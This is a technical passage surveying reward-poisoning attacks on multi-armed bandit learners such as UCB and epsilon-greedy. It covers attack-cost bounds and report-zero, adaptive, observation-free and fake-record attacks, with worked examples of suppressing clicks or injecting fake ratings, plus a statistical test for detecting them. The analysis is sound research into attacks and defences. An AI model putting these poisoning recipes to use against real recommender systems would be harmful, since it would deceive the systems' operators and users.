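Rangi and colleagues first prove that UCB never neglects an arm completely, whatever rewards it sees. They call this property conservativeness. Let $t_0$ be large enough that

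$$\frac{t_0}{(\log t_0)^2}\ge36K^2.$$

Then by any round $t\ge t_0$, UCB has pulled every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times. At a million rounds, $\log(t/2)$ is about 13.1, so every arm has at least 14 pulls. The condition on $t_0$ holds at a million rounds for up to 12 arms. The result holds with certainty because UCB makes no random choices and the proof covers any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, including one chosen by an attacker.

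Suppose, for contradiction, that by round t, some k of the arms have each been pulled fewer than $\log(t/2)$ times. Divide the rounds from t/2 to 3t/4 into $k\log(t/2)$ blocks of equal length. These k arms have fewer pulls in total than there are blocks, so UCB pulls none of them in at least one block.

Throughout that block, the index of every neglected arm is above

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\log(t/2)}{\log(t/2)}}=\sqrt8\approx2.83,$$

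because its average cannot be below 0. Any other arm has an average of at most 1, and its bonus is at most 1 once it has $8\log(3t/4)$ pulls. Its index is then at most 2, and UCB prefers a neglected arm. The other arms can therefore fill only about $8\log(3t/4)$ rounds of the block each, and the block is too long for that.

For example, with two arms and a million rounds, the block has about 19,000 rounds, and the one arm that is not neglected can account for at most 109 of them.

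The margin is wide because the bound is loose. If UCB still pulls the target near round one million, no other arm's index can exceed the target's, which is at most about 1.01. An arm whose average is at least 0 needs about 108 pulls before its index is that low. A successful attack on UCB therefore involves at least about $8\log T$ pulls of each non-target arm, even if the target always gives a reward of 1 and the attacker reports only zeros for the others.

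Work unrelated to attacks has found similar minimum pull counts. *Regulating Greed Over Time* (Tracà and Rudin, 2015, later revised), a paper on retail pricing, shows that UCB with bounded rewards pulls every arm at least on the order of log T times. Tracà and Rudin use this to check that a shop has tried every price often enough before it stops experimenting in a busy season. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound on pulls for unaltered random rewards. The bound is higher for arms close to the best one and holds only with high probability.

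### Why the attacker must spend on the order of log T

The forced pulls protect the learner by diluting any perturbation. If an attacker changes an arm's rewards by a total of C over N pulls, that arm's average moves by at most C/N, and N keeps growing because UCB keeps pulling the arm.

Theorem 1 of Rangi and colleagues turns this into a limit on the damage. Take any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and any positive a with $a\gamma\le1/2$, and let T be larger than both $t_0^{1/(1-a\gamma)}$ and $e^{4^a}$. If the attack cost is at most $(\log T)^{1-\gamma}$, then the expected regret of UCB is at most

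$$c_1\Big(T^{1-a\gamma}\max_i(\mu^*-\mu_i)+\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\log T}{\mu^*-\mu_i}\Big)$$

for some constant $c_1$. This grows more slowly than T, so the attack fails. A larger a gives a lower regret but requires a longer horizon.

For example, with $\gamma=1/2$ and $a=1$, the theorem applies to two arms once there are at least about 170 million rounds. If an attacker changes the rewards by at most $\sqrt{\log T}\approx4.6$ in total over $T=10^9$ rounds, the learner's regret is on the order of $\sqrt T\approx32{,}000$, up to a constant factor.

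For a fixed $\gamma$, the theorem does not quite show that the attacker needs a total on the order of $\log T$, because a total of $\log T/\log\log T$ is of lower order but still eventually exceeds $(\log T)^{1-\gamma}$. The proof closes this gap if $\gamma$ may shrink as $T$ grows. The simplest version starts from the assumption that the attacker's total is at most $\theta\log T$ for some $\theta<1$.

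After round $2T^\theta$, every arm has more than $\theta\log T$ pulls, so C/N is less than 1. A number between 0 and 1 is no larger than its square root, and C is less than $\log t$ by then, which gives

$$\frac CN\le\sqrt{\frac CN}\le\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}.$$

The right-hand side is about 35% of UCB's bonus. The remaining 65% is still large enough to cover the noise in rewards between 0 and 1, and the usual analysis of UCB applies with slightly worse constants. From then on, UCB pulls each inferior arm only on the order of $\log T$ times. Even if UCB pulled an inferior arm in every earlier round, that would add only about $2T^\theta$ pulls, a vanishing fraction of $T$.

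The total size of the changes a successful attacker makes to the rewards must therefore be at least on the order of $\log T$. The attacker must also alter at least on the order of $\log T$ rewards, because no single change can exceed 1.

Rangi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it makes regret grow in proportion to T. An attack that wastes one round in ten would qualify, although this is far less than getting the learner to pull the target in nearly every round. Because this criterion is weaker, their lower bound covers more attacks. It also applies to any attack that makes the learner pull an inferior arm in nearly every round, since that causes linear regret too.

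They use Markov's inequality to extend the lower bound to attackers who limit only their expected cost. Under the weak criterion, an attacker could decide at random at the start whether to attack. With a 1% chance of attacking, the expected cost would fall to a hundredth and the expected regret would still be proportional to $T$. The bound on expected cost can therefore establish the order $\log T$ but not a specific constant factor.

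### Reporting zero for every other arm

A very simple attack achieves this order. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker reports a reward of 0:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}r_t^0&\text{if } I_t=K,\\0&\text{if } I_t\neq K.\end{cases}$$

The attacker only needs to see which arm the learner pulled. It does not need to know the arms' mean rewards or the noise level, keep averages, or read the genuine reward. For example, if a news site records a 0 when no feedback arrives, the attacker could block the click reports of every article except the target.

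The proof is the one for the oracle attack, with the target's mean $\mu_K$ as the margin. If the algorithm's regret is at most $B\log T$ divided by the shortfall, summed over the inferior arms, the expected number of non-target pulls is at most

$$\frac{B(K-1)\log T}{\mu_K^2}.$$

The expected attack cost has the same upper bound, since each alteration is at most 1. Rangi and colleagues' Proposition 1 guarantees only that the learner pulls the target in a constant fraction of rounds. But the proof shows that the learner pulls it in all but $O(\log T)$ rounds, so the attack also meets the stricter definition of success.

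They concede that setting every reward to zero may be excessive, and propose a gentler attack that subtracts twice the estimated gap from the reward. As written, this attack can turn a reward of 0 into a negative number, even though their model does not allow negative rewards. An attacker on a click log could instead erase a random share of the clicks. Erasing 60% of article 1's clicks would lower its recorded click rate from 0.5 to 0.2, just below article 3's 0.3.

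Against UCB, the gentler attack erases more than five times as many clicks in total. It erases 0.3 clicks per pull of article 1 instead of 0.5, but the margin shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, so UCB pulls article 1 about nine times as often.

### How the log T and √log T results fit together

Zuo showed that an attacker can control UCB with a total perturbation of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, apart from factors of order $\log\log T$. This is consistent with the lower bound of order $\log T$ because the two theorems cover different kinds of perturbation. Rangi and colleagues note that unbounded rewards may make the smaller total possible.

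Both rates follow from the comparison of indices behind Zuo's lower bound. Apart from estimation errors and the target's own tiny bonus, suppressing a better arm i that has $N_i$ pulls costs at least

$$N_i(\mu_i-\mu_K)+\sqrt{8N_i\log T}.$$

This amount is smallest for a single pull, which is enough if the attacker can report any number. If reports cannot go below 0, arm i's index is at least $\sqrt{8(\log T)/N_i}$. This has to fall to about $\mu_K$, which requires

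$$N_i\ge\frac{8\log T}{\mu_K^2}.$$

Substituting this number of pulls gives a minimum cost of

$$\frac{8\mu_i\log T}{\mu_K^2}.$$

Reporting zeros changes the rewards by exactly this much, because it removes $\mu_i$ per pull on average. Against UCB, no attack with bounded rewards can suppress a better arm with a smaller total change, except for lower-order terms. Raising the target's rewards instead would again require a total change proportional to T. However, the report-zero attack also changes rewards unnecessarily on arms worse than the target, which UCB would mostly abandon without interference.

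### Targets near the bottom of the range

The general bound has $\mu_K^2$ in its denominator, so it grows quickly as the target's mean reward falls. It is $4B(K-1)\log T$ for a mean of 0.5 and $400B(K-1)\log T$ for a mean of 0.05.

The table shows how this affects UCB with two arms over a million rounds when the attacker reports zero reward for every pull of the non-target arm. The second column leaves out the target arm's exploration bonus, and the third includes it.

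| Target's mean | Pulls of the other arm, simple formula | Pulls of the other arm, with the target's bonus | Target's share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 442 | about 420 | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 11,052 | about 9,000 | 99.1% |
| 0.05 | 44,210 | about 30,000 | 97% |
| 0.01 | more than a million | about 229,000 | 77% |
| 0 | infinite | 500,000 | 50% |

If the target arm's mean reward is 0.01, the attack eventually succeeds, and only about 1% of a hundred million rounds would go to the other arm. If the mean is exactly 0, the attack never succeeds, because every recorded reward is 0, the two arms look identical, and UCB divides its pulls evenly between them. The attacker still has to erase every click on the other arm, so the number of erased clicks grows in proportion to T. An attacker who must stay within the allowed range can lower the other arms' rewards to the bottom of it, but not below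 a target that is already there.

The row for 0.01 is the realistic one for much of the web, where click rates are low and the attacker's target arm is usually unpopular.

Epsilon-greedy gives such targets less protection. It has no exploration bonus, so the target's average only has to exceed the others by some margin, however small. If the attacker reports zeros for the other arms from the start, a single click on the target achieves this, and the learner chooses the target in every exploitation round from then on. The attacker then only has to erase the clicks from exploration pulls, whose number does not depend on the target's mean. The first click may take a long time if the learner breaks ties in favour of other arms, and it never comes if the target's mean is 0. Otherwise, the fixed range barely affects the attack on epsilon-greedy, whose attack cost was already of order $\log T$ with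 unlimited perturbations.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* tests the report-zero attack on UCB with ten films from the MovieLens ratings, counting four stars or more as 1 and anything less as 0. The target film has a mean reward of 11/669, or about 0.016. UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the million rounds. The calculation behind the table, adapted to ten arms and the experiment's narrower bonus, predicts 48%.

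The same paper's attack works even for a target at the bottom of the range, but it adds fake records to the data collected before the learner starts. The number of fake records grows on the order of $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, and for targets near the bottom, about two thirds of them give the target the top rating.

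## What if the attacker cannot alter every reward or does not know the algorithm?

A fixed reward range makes the attack more expensive but rarely stops it. Limits on the attacker's access and knowledge might do more, because the attacks that Jun and colleagues designed assume a great deal of both:

- The attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and what that arm really paid.
- The attacker can change any reward in any round before the learner uses it.
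- The attacker knows which algorithm the learner runs.
- The attacker knows the noise level $\sigma$.
- Each arm's genuine rewards come from one fixed distribution for the whole run.

Knowing the algorithm matters because the ceiling for epsilon-greedy is too high for UCB, which would keep pulling a suppressed arm in a constant fraction of rounds. The ceiling for UCB is lower by the margin $\Delta_0$, so it also keeps the target ahead under epsilon-greedy, and the only drawback is that the attacker subtracts more than necessary. An attacker who knows only that the learner runs one of these two algorithms can therefore use the UCB attack.

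Three other attacks each remove one of these requirements. Liu and Shroff's adaptive attack does not require knowledge of the algorithm. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021) show how an attacker can control the learner without seeing its choices. In Zeng and colleagues' fake data injection model, the attacker only adds fake records and leaves genuine rewards unchanged.

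| Attack | Sees the learner's choices | Alters genuine rewards | Knows the algorithm | Also knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attacks | yes | yes | yes | noise level |
| Adaptive attack | yes | yes | no | noise level |
| Observation-free attack | no | yes, for all arms at once | yes | horizon, target's mean |
| Fake data injection | yes | no | yes | noise level, horizon |

All of these attacks still need fixed reward distributions, because they rely on the target arm's expected reward not falling over time. But news articles tend to get fewer clicks as they age. If article 3's click rate halves after the attacker has suppressed the others, its average can fall below theirs, and the learner may switch.

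### An attack that works without knowing the algorithm

The adaptive attack imitates the oracle described earlier. Each time the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts from the reward the estimated gap between that arm and the target, plus both arms' confidence radii. The attacker can compute this amount from its own log of arms and genuine rewards, without knowing the learner's selection rule.

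If event E holds, the perturbation always exceeds the arm's gap, so every non-target arm appears to pay less than the target on average. A learner with low regret then has to settle on the target, whatever method it uses. Liu and Shroff assume that the learner's regret is of order $\log T$ on every set of means, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learner pulls the target in $T-o(T)$ rounds and the attack cost is at most of order

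$$\sum_{i<K}\big(\Delta_i+4\beta(1)\big)\log T.$$

A perturbation can exceed the gap by at most $4\beta(1)$. With two arms, a noise level of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, this term is about 1.25, so it makes up most of the bound when the gap is 0.1.

The proof is flawed because it reuses the argument for constant perturbations, even though the altered means here rise toward the target's mean as the confidence radii shrink.

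The difference matters for UCB. Suppose every reward equals its arm's mean, which the sub-Gaussian condition permits. After N pulls of arm 1 and many more of the target, arm 1's recorded average is below the target's by the average of $\beta(1),\dots,\beta(N)$, which is close to $4\sigma\sqrt{(\log N)/N}$ for large N. UCB's bonus for arm 1 at the horizon is $3\sigma\sqrt{(\log T)/N}$. The two are equal when $16\log N=9\log T$, so UCB pulls arm 1 on the order of $T^{9/16}$ times. In a trillion rounds, that is several million pulls, whereas the theorem gives a number of order $\log T$, which is about 28.

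The attack still succeeds, because $T^{9/16}$ is a vanishing fraction of $T$, but the total change to the rewards is no longer logarithmic in $T$. For UCB, the attacker can fix this by subtracting a further fixed margin $\xi$, as the oracle does. By the usual UCB analysis, each non-target arm is then pulled at most $36\sigma^2(\log T)/\xi^2$ times.

In Liu and Shroff's simulations, the adaptive attack changed rewards by only slightly more in total than the specialised attack on epsilon-greedy, but by much more than the one on UCB. The earlier two-arm example with a gap of 0.1 shows why. The UCB attack's single large perturbation keeps UCB from pulling arm 1 for longer than the simulation's 100,000 rounds. The adaptive attack subtracts 0.72 at arm 1's first pull, and UCB pulls the arm again around round 165 and repeatedly after that.

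The same paper concludes that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an adaptive online attack. Theorem 4 does not quite prove this, because an algorithm could have low regret when mean rewards are fixed but behave differently when the means drift. For rewards between 0 and 1, the report-zero attack that Rangi and colleagues analysed supports the conclusion better, because it keeps the altered means fixed at 0.

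### An attack that never sees the learner's choices

If the learner picks arms partly at random, a weak attacker cannot copy the earlier attacks while keeping its total changes to the rewards small. It would have to lower the non-target rewards in every round in case the learner pulled one of those arms.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by carrying out the whole attack in the opening rounds. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

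1. For $C_1$ rounds, the attacker sets the rewards of all arms to 0.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and all other rewards to 0.
3. The attacker stops, and the learner receives genuine rewards for the rest of the run.

The attacker must also set the target arm's opening rewards to zero. While all arms look equally worthless, the learner keeps trying all of them and records many zeros for each. If the target looked better from the start, the learner would switch to it at once and record only a few zeros for the other arms, so a handful of later pulls would be enough to correct their averages.

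For UCB, the paper uses the bonus $\sqrt{(\log T)/N}$. While all averages are 0, UCB always pulls the arm with the fewest pulls, so it takes the arms in turn. Setting

$$C_1=\frac{K\log T}{\mu_K^2}$$

gives each arm $(\log T)/\mu_K^2$ zeros, which brings its index down to exactly $\mu_K$. A non-target arm's index then stays at $\mu_K$ until UCB pulls that arm again.

When the target starts returning 1, UCB pulls it every round. About $\frac{\mu_K}{1-\mu_K}\cdot\frac{C_1}{K}$ of these rewards raise its recorded average back to its true mean. After that, genuine rewards keep the average near $\mu_K$. With probability at least $1-1/T$, the target's bonus always exceeds any random drop of the average below $\mu_K$, so the target's index stays above $\mu_K$ and UCB never pulls another arm.

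Here the attacker needs to raise the target arm's rewards only briefly, because the other arms' low averages stop changing once the learner stops pulling them. When the attacker had to raise the target's rewards for the whole run, the total change required was impractically large.

The simulation had two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8, and the attacker targeted the worse one. With $T=50{,}000$, the formula gives 34 rounds in which every reward is zero, followed by roughly 68 in which only the target arm gives a reward. The simulation used 34 and 66. After these 100 rounds, UCB almost never pulled the better arm.

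Xu and colleagues count cost as the number of rounds in which the attacker changes at least one arm's reward, even if the learner pulls a different arm. No single reward changes by more than 1, so the attack cost as defined earlier is at most this number. For UCB, this number is of order $K(\log T)/\mu_K^2$.

On the news site, UCB has the wider bonus $1.5\sqrt{(\log t)/N}$, and the same calculation for a million rounds gives about 1,040 rounds of zeros and 150 rounds of clicks on article 3. The attacker could block all click reports for the first 1,040 page views and then fake a click at each of the next 150. Without seeing the learner's choices, the attacker changes the recorded clicks by about 520 in total, less than twice the roughly 300 for an attacker who sees every choice and reports zeros.

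Epsilon-greedy is harder to control this way because it keeps exploring after the attacker stops. Each exploration pull of a better arm returns an uncorrupted reward, so the attacker must supply enough zeros at the start to offset all of these rewards. If the learner explores with the same probability $\epsilon$ in every round, the number of corrupted rounds is of order $\epsilon T/\mu_K+K$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\epsilon=T^{-1/3}$, this grows like $T^{2/3}$.

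The constants in that proof are large. For a target mean of 0.5 and a million rounds, the opening phase alone would last about 830,000 rounds, but 300 corrupted rounds were enough in the 50,000-round simulation. With the decaying schedule $cK/t$, later exploration gives each arm only on the order of $c\log T$ genuine rewards, so the attacker should need far fewer zeros. The paper does not analyse that case.

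#### Which algorithms the attack covers

Xu and colleagues also prove a general result for what they call mean-based algorithms, which choose arms using only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. A higher average must never make an arm less likely to be chosen, and unless an arm has the highest average, more pulls must never make it more likely to be chosen. UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are all mean-based.

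For every mean-based algorithm with sublinear regret, there is a bandit problem on which the attack forces linear expected regret while corrupting a vanishing fraction of rounds. The argument works because the learner cannot tell a poisoned average from a genuine one. Suppose that, after the attack, the better arm's average stays below $\mu_K/4$ and the target's above $\mu_K/2$. If the learner still pulled the better arm often, it would also do so in an unattacked problem where the two arms had true means of $\mu_K/4$ and $\mu_K/2$. Its regret there would be linear, which contradicts the assumption of sublinear regret.

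This result is weaker than the one for UCB. It guarantees only that each algorithm has at least one problem on which it does badly, and even there the learner may escape the attack with constant probability.

EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards chosen by an adversary, is not mean-based. It divides each reward by the probability of pulling that arm, and its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards fixed before each choice. Corrupting $o(T)$ rounds changes any arm's total reward by at most $o(T)$, so a weak attacker with that budget cannot force linear regret. The guarantee does not cover a strong attacker, who can see which arm the learner pulls and then lower only that arm's reward. Ma and Zhou's attack on learners like EXP3 relies on this ability.

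#### What the attacker still has to know

To set $C_1$ and $C_2$, the attacker needs to know the algorithm, the horizon and the target's mean. If the mean is unknown, the attacker can keep setting rewards to zero for longer while averaging the target's genuine rewards, and move on once the estimate is accurate enough. The amount of corruption needed against UCB stays of the same order. But the attacker now has to observe genuine rewards. The paper's stopping rule also depends on the number of times the target has been pulled, which an attacker who never observes the learner would not know.

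A low mean reward $\mu_K$ for the target arm is a bigger obstacle because the attack cost grows with $1/\mu_K^2$. According to *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the cost is no longer a vanishing fraction of the number of rounds $T$ once $\mu_K$ falls to the order of $\sqrt{K(\log T)/T}$. With ten arms and a million rounds, this threshold is about 0.012, a realistic click rate. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025) extends the approach to two UCB-style algorithms that rank lists of items.

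### Adding fake records instead of altering genuine ones

Zeng and colleagues model an attacker who submits fake records through fake accounts. Each record contains an arm and a reward within the allowed range, and the learner treats it like a genuine one.

Their suppression lemma gives the waiting time already used to find the cheapest attack on UCB. Suppose arm i has n records, and its average is no higher than the ceiling

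$$\ell=\hat\mu_K-2\beta(N_K)-3\sigma\delta_0,$$

where $\delta_0$ sets the size of the margin. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, UCB does not pull arm i before round $e^{n\delta_0^2}$.

Since legal rewards allow only a small margin, the attacker waits until the arm has enough pulls for that margin to last. With

$$n=\frac{\log T}{\delta_0^2},$$

the arm stays away until the horizon.

The single-batch attack, which the paper calls Simultaneous Injection, follows directly. When a non-target arm reaches this number of pulls, the attacker adds a batch of fake records with the lowest legal reward $r_{\min}$, just large enough to bring the average down to the ceiling. If the arm has N records with average $\hat\mu_i$, the number of fakes m has to satisfy

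$$\frac{N\hat\mu_i+m\,r_{\min}}{N+m}\le\ell,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad m\ge N\,\frac{\hat\mu_i-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}.$$

Since N is of order $\log T$, so is m. The paper measures attack cost by the number of fake records and also by that number times $\mu_i-r_{\min}$, the distance between the fake reward and the arm's true mean. Both measures grow with $\log T$ and become very large as the ceiling approaches $r_{\min}$.

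The attacker can mix fake rewards of different values as long as their average lies below the ceiling, but this takes more records than using only the minimum reward. For systems that would notice a sudden flood of bad reviews, the rate-limited version sends small batches with waiting times in between, and its attack cost is of the same order.

Epsilon-greedy needs a different calculation because it keeps exploring at random after the batch. The attacker must add enough fake rewards to offset both the genuine rewards already recorded and those that later exploration will add. If $\epsilon_t$ falls like $1/t$ and the attacker acts early, the number of fake rewards is again of order $\log T$. On the news site, ignoring the allowance for estimation error, suppressing article 1 takes about two fake page views without a click for every three genuine views, past or future.

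### The MovieLens test

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB using ratings for ten MovieLens films, converted to rewards of 0 and 1. The target was the least popular of the ten. They set $\sigma=0.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\delta_0=0.2$, and averaged 20 runs, each with a total of one million genuine and fake records. UCB chose the target in 99.68% of selections under both the single-batch and the rate-limited attack. When they added the same fake records at random times instead, UCB chose it in 0.02% of selections.

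Almost all of the 0.32% of pulls that didn't go to the target film happened while the attacker was waiting. The attacker has to let UCB pull each of the nine other films $(\log 10^6)/0.2^2\approx346$ times before adding anything to the rewards, for a total of 3,114 pulls, or 0.31% of a million. UCB never pulled these films again after that first batch.

The test does not satisfy the assumption of the theorem, however. The theorem requires

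$$r_{\min}<\mu_K-3\beta(1)-3\sigma\delta_0.$$

With these parameters, $3\beta(1)$ is about 5.4 and $3\sigma\delta_0$ is 0.3, so the target's mean would have to be above 5.7, which is impossible with rewards between 0 and 1. The test therefore relies on the paper's relaxed condition, which only requires the lowest reward to be below the ceiling when the attacker injects the batch. By then the target has been pulled many times, so its radius is much smaller than $\beta(1)$.

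Even the relaxed condition is hard to meet. Suppose the target has also been pulled 346 times when the first rival reaches that number. Two radii then total 0.32, and the ceiling is 0.62 below the target's average. Rewards of zero are below that ceiling only if the target's average is above 0.62. Most viewers therefore probably liked even the least popular film in the test.

If the target averages 0.7 and a rival averages 0.8, each with 346 pulls, the ceiling is about 0.076 and the formula gives roughly 3,300 fake ratings of 0 for that rival. Nine such rivals would take about 30,000 fake ratings, or 3% of all records. The 3,114 non-target pulls would then be 0.32% of the remaining genuine selections, which equals the reported share. The real averages in the test may have been different, though.

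Each fake record shrinks the rival's bonus as well as its average, but the formula omits the effect on the bonus, so the batch is larger than necessary. With the same allowance for a fall in the target's average, about 920 zeros would keep the rival's index below the target's through round one million.

The attack depends heavily on acting early, as the failure of the randomly timed records shows. If UCB has already shown a popular film 100,000 times, with an average reward of 0.8, then 3,000 fake zeros lower that average only to 0.78. The attacker would need far more records to lower it much further.

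A second test, on Thompson sampling, is weaker evidence about bounded rewards. The learner chose the target 99.99% of the time after fewer than 18 fake records on average. By the paper's formula, so few records could suffice only if the lowest allowed reward was below about −17, far below the genuine rewards, which were mostly between 0.3 and 1.1.

### How realistic is the fake-data attacker?

Fake accounts are easier to obtain than access to a reward pipeline, but the attacker in this model still needs inside information. When to inject fake rewards depends on how often the learner has pulled each arm, and how many to inject depends on the recorded averages. A review site may publish average ratings and review counts, but it is less likely to publish how often its algorithm has recommended each restaurant.

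The model also assumes that genuine feedback arrives only for arms the learner pulls. But customers also review restaurants they found without the recommender, and these reviews dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues show that the attack cost stays sublinear if such reviews arrive at a sublinear rate. If they arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to add fake reviews in proportion to T.

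*Beyond Reward Suppression* shows that an attacker without access during the run can still control the learner by attacking its initial data. If the target's mean is well above the lowest reward, on the order of $K\log T$ records are enough to make UCB choose the target in every later round with high probability, and no attack of this kind can succeed with asymptotically fewer.

Targets near the bottom of the range require far more fake records, because the fake top ratings have to offset a whole run of genuine low rewards. In the paper's MovieLens test, UCB chose the unpopular target film in every round after this attack. The formula for the minimum number of fake records gives about 124,000 for ten films and a million rounds, or one record in eight.

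## Can the learner notice that rewards were altered?

All the attacks so far assume the learner accepts every recorded reward without checking it. Zeng and colleagues leave anomaly detection to future work. But a learner keeps its past rewards, and an arm whose rewards were high at first and low ever since is suspicious. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, build a statistical test on this idea and work out which attacks can evade it.

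### The test

After every round, the learner draws an interval around each arm's recorded average:

$$\big(\hat\mu_i(t)-\beta(N_i(t)),\;\hat\mu_i(t)+\beta(N_i(t))\big).$$

The learner uses the same radius $\beta$ as the attackers, with an error probability $\delta$ that it chooses. If all of an arm's rewards come from one distribution, its intervals from different rounds should all contain the same true mean. The learner declares an attack as soon as some arm's intervals no longer share a point.

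Intervals on a line all share a point unless two of them are disjoint, so the learner only needs to store and compare two numbers per arm, the highest lower end and the lowest upper end so far.

Without an attack, the probability of a false alarm on any arm in any round is at most $\delta$. The recorded averages are then the pre-attack averages, and under event E, which has probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of them lies within its radius of the true mean. So $\mu_i$ belongs to all of arm i's intervals, and there is no alarm. The real rate should be lower, because a stray average triggers an alarm only if it differs from another average of the same arm by at least the sum of their radii.

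### An arm that starts at 1.0

With ten arms, a noise level of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta(1)\approx0.36$ and $\beta(2)\approx0.28$. The first reward of arm 1 is 1.0, so its first interval runs from 0.64 to 1.36. The target's only reward so far is 0.

If the learner now pulls arm 1 again, the attack on UCB with a margin of 0.1 lowers the arm's average to −0.82. The second interval runs from −1.10 to −0.54, far below the first, so the learner raises the alarm. Lowering the average only to 0 would also trigger the alarm, because the interval would then end at 0.28, still below the first.

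Nor does patience help. The table gives the lowest average that arm 1 can have after a given number of pulls without an alarm.

| Pulls of arm 1 | Radius | Lowest average without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The limit rises toward 0.64 as the radius shrinks, and it is never anywhere near the target's mean of 0.

The learner can detect the attack on UCB even when the gap is small. In the earlier two-arm example, arm 1 has a mean of 0.1, and the attacker lowers its average to −0.725 in round 3. With $\delta=0.05$, the two intervals are (−0.21, 0.41) and (−0.97, −0.47). They do not overlap, so the learner detects the attack at the first perturbation. This early in the run, the two radii in the attacker's ceiling exceed the test's tolerance.

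The attack on epsilon-greedy is detectable from a shift in the opposite direction. In the worked example, it changes the first reward of arm 1 to −0.618 and then leaves rewards of 0.1 unaltered. These raise the average until, at the fourth pull, the interval lies entirely above the one at the first pull.

Fake records can also trigger the test. In the earlier illustration of the fake-data attack, a film has 346 genuine ratings averaging 0.8. About 200 of the roughly 3,300 fake zeros would be enough to separate the intervals.

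### What an undetected attack on UCB can achieve

Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues concerns arm 1, the arm that the learner pulls first. It is most useful when this is also the best arm. Let $r_1$ be the reward that the learner records in that round, and let

$$D=r_1-\mu_K-\beta(1)$$

be the amount by which it exceeds the target's mean plus one radius. If D is positive and the test has raised no alarm, then with probability at least $1-1/T^3$ the number of target pulls is at most

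$$\max\left\{\frac{3C(T)}{D},\;\frac{81\sigma^2\log T}{D^2},\;\Big(\frac{\pi^2K}{3\delta}\Big)^{2/5}\right\}.$$

The second and third terms are tiny compared with T. In the ten-arm example, D is 0.64, and over a million rounds these terms are about 27 and 13. Any pulls of the target beyond that must come from the first term. To get the target pulled in nearly all of the million rounds, the attacker would have to change the rewards by at least about 213,000 in total. An undetected attack therefore either fails or requires a total change to the rewards that grows linearly in T.

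The proof compares indices again. As long as there is no alarm, arm 1's first and current intervals overlap, so its average is above $r_1-\beta(1)-\beta(N_1)$. Once t exceeds the third term of the bound, the arm's bonus is larger than $\beta(N_1)$, and its index stays above

$$r_1-\beta(1)=\mu_K+D.$$

UCB pulls the target only once the target's index reaches this level. The bonus, random variation in the rewards and the attacker's perturbations can each help lift the index above $\mu_K$. After $81\sigma^2(\log T)/D^2$ pulls of the target, the bonus is at most $D/3$, and random variation adds less than $D/3$ except with negligible probability. The attacker therefore has to raise the target's average reward by more than $D/3$, so the total perturbation must grow with the number of target pulls.

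Corollary 1 turns the lemma into a detection probability. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability at least $1-p$ at every sufficiently long horizon. Then for any $s>0$ and large enough T, the test detects it with probability at least

$$1-\frac{p}{1-1/T^3}-\mathbb{P}\big(r_1\le\mu_K+\beta(1)+s\big).$$

The attack can go undetected only if the first reward is low, or if the first reward is high and the attack fails. The second case is rare for an attack that nearly always succeeds.

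The minimum detection rate for any successful attack that leaves the first reward unchanged depends on the gap. With Gaussian rewards, ten arms and negligible p and s, it is about 99% for a gap of six noise levels, 50% for 3.6 and 5% for two. The attack by Jun and colleagues is easier to detect, as the two-arm example shows.

### The same result for epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy has no bonus to offset the radius $\beta(N_1)$, so the learner must first pull arm 1 often enough to make the radius small. Random exploration ensures this. Lemma 4 assumes the usual decaying schedule with c at least 3. If D is positive and there is no alarm, then with probability at least $1-\eta-T^{-3.5}-1/\log T$, where $\eta$ is any chosen error probability, the number of target pulls is at most the usual number of exploration pulls plus

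$$\max\left\{C_1\log T,\;\frac{81\sigma^2\log T}{D^2},\;\frac{3C(T)}{D},\;C_2\right\}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on T. A corollary like the one for UCB follows.

The rate is the same as for UCB, but the guarantee is much weaker at practical horizons. $C_1$ grows with the square of cK. In the ten-arm example with c = 3, the first term is about 44,000 at a million rounds, and the $1/\log T$ term in the error probability is still 7%.

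### When an attack can escape

Wang and colleagues call an attack stealthy if, on every bandit, the probability of detection is at most $\delta$, the limit on the probability of a false alarm. They assume the attacker knows $\delta$. Their Theorems 1 and 2 show that the threshold in the lemmas is sharp. If the first reward is less than $\beta(1)$ above the target's mean, a stealthy attack can control UCB or epsilon-greedy with high probability while changing the rewards by a total of order $\log T$. This is possible because the test allows arm 1's average to drop by about $\beta(1)$, which is enough to bring it below the target's.

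This happens when the gap is small relative to the noise, or when an unlucky first reward makes a good arm look mediocre. As the first reward gets closer to the threshold, the attack cost grows in proportion to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ against UCB and $\sigma^4/\Delta^4$ against epsilon-greedy, where $\Delta$ is how far the first reward falls short of the threshold.

The test also compares an arm's average reward only with that arm's own earlier averages. If a distortion starts with the arm's first pull and never changes, the averages vary exactly as they would without it. The oracle attack does this when it subtracts the same amount from every reward an arm gives. The detection rates above therefore hold only if the attacker leaves the first reward unaltered. An attacker who does not know the means cannot reliably choose a constant that early.

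An arm pulled only once has a single interval, so there is no other interval for it to conflict with. Under Zuo's attack, UCB typically pulls each non-target arm only once, so this test would miss the attack, though an outlier check might catch it.

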